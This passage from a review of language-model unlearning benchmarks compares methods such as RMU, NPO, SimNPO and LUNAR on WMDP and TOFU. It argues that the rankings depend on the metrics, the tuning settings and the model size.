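A model may store facts from a short round of fine-tuning differently from facts that appeared throughout pretraining. Some evidence for this comes from models that handle images and text, where NPO removed knowledge added by fine-tuning much faster than pretraining knowledge. That helps explain why one benchmark is harder than another, but the experiment tested only NPO, so it can't show that the type of knowledge changes which method scores best.

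The table gives some reason to doubt that the methods' ranking depends on whether the knowledge was added or came from pretraining. ConceptGuard uses added material and WMDP uses pretraining knowledge, yet RMU, SimNPO and gradient difference rank in the same order on ConceptGuard and on WMDP's biology exam. TOFU also uses added material, but its order matches ConceptGuard's only in Kim and colleagues' tests, not in either of the *OpenUnlearning* rankings. A proper test would compare the same facts as added material and as pretraining knowledge, which none of these studies does. Kim and colleagues showed where answers form only for TOFU's added facts, because their experiment needs a model trained only on the retained data.

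#### Metrics that reward different failures

The evidence that the metrics themselves cause disagreement is much stronger. *OpenUnlearning* reversed the order of all four methods by dropping one score, using the same models and data. In a smaller example from Wu and Zhou, RMU came last of the four original methods on Qwen by forget quality but second by extraction strength, again on the same models.

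LUNAR's results fit this explanation too. It teaches a model to decline, which WMDP's usual scoring doesn't allow, and the refusal-based methods that Fan and colleagues tested also did badly on WMDP. LUNAR might do well on MUBench, which counts refusals as successes, but none of these studies tested it there.

Researchers who use the same exam can still count different results as success. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report results under WMDP's name for the harmless substitute exams in economics, law and physics, and treat the lowest accuracy as the best. Their own method wins with 14–15%, which is so far below chance that the model must still have some information about the answers. If they had ranked the eight unlearning methods by how close they came to chance, theirs would have come last in all three subjects.

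#### Settings and data

Settings can affect a result as much as the choice of method. Four studies tested unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology exam, so it is fair to compare their raw scores, in percent.

| Study | No unlearning | RMU | NPO | SimNPO | Gradient difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 63.7 | 31.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Diamant and colleagues | 65.9 | 31.7 | 25.3 | 45.6 | not tested |
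| Kim and colleagues | 64.7 | 45.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 | 49.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | 64.5 | 40.9 | 48.2 | not tested | 24.7 |

The starting scores agree to within about two points, so nearly all of the variation comes from the unlearning. NPO's scores range from chance level to 50%. It does better than RMU in Diamant and colleagues' tests and worse in the two studies below. RMU's highest and lowest scores differ by 14 points, which is more than the gap between the best and worst of the five older methods in Kim and colleagues' comparison. RMU's scores differ even more on Yi-34B, from 30.7% in Li and colleagues' tests to 51.2% in Wang and colleagues'.

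Differences in experimental setup explain some of the differences in scores. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia as the retain set for RMU, while Kim and colleagues deliberately used texts closer to the forget set, which makes the task harder and arguably more realistic. Kim and colleagues also searched for RMU's layer only between layers 20 and 25, while Li and colleagues edited early or middle layers. Wang and colleagues took the settings for older methods from the original papers where they could, but ran a search to tune their own method.

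TOFU has the same problem. Gupta and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both tested SimNPO on Llama 3.2 3B, but its forget quality on the 10% split was above 0.9 in one study and 0.02 in the other. RMU's utility on Llama 3.1 8B was zero in Block and colleagues' tests and 0.94 in Kim and colleagues'. Part of that gap arises because Kim and colleagues average three ROUGE scores instead of using TOFU's nine-part score.

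A narrower version of this explanation is that researchers tune a method on one benchmark and reuse the settings on another. This may apply to Wu and Zhou, who tuned their token selection on TOFU and warn that other datasets may need different settings. It doesn't explain why LUNAR went from best to worst among the older methods in Kim and colleagues' results, because they tuned every method separately for each benchmark, model and split.

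There is good evidence that both metrics and settings affect how the methods rank. Their effects can easily combine, because researchers use a metric to choose settings. Added facts could plausibly affect the ranking too, but this is untested.

### Small and old models

Nearly all of these comparisons use models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and the largest, Yi-34B, has 34 billion. Llama 2, Phi-1.5, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B all date from 2023. None of these studies tested unlearning on today's leading systems, which are far more capable. A stronger model also has more knowledge to remove than Zephyr, which had learned only about a quarter of the cybersecurity answers before unlearning.

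The ranking of methods changes even among small models from one family. Among the five older methods Kim and colleagues compared on TOFU's 5% split, LUNAR ranked first on the Llama model with 8 billion weights, second on the one with 3 billion, and tied for last on the one with 1 billion. There is little reason to expect a ranking from models of this size to hold for a system many times larger.
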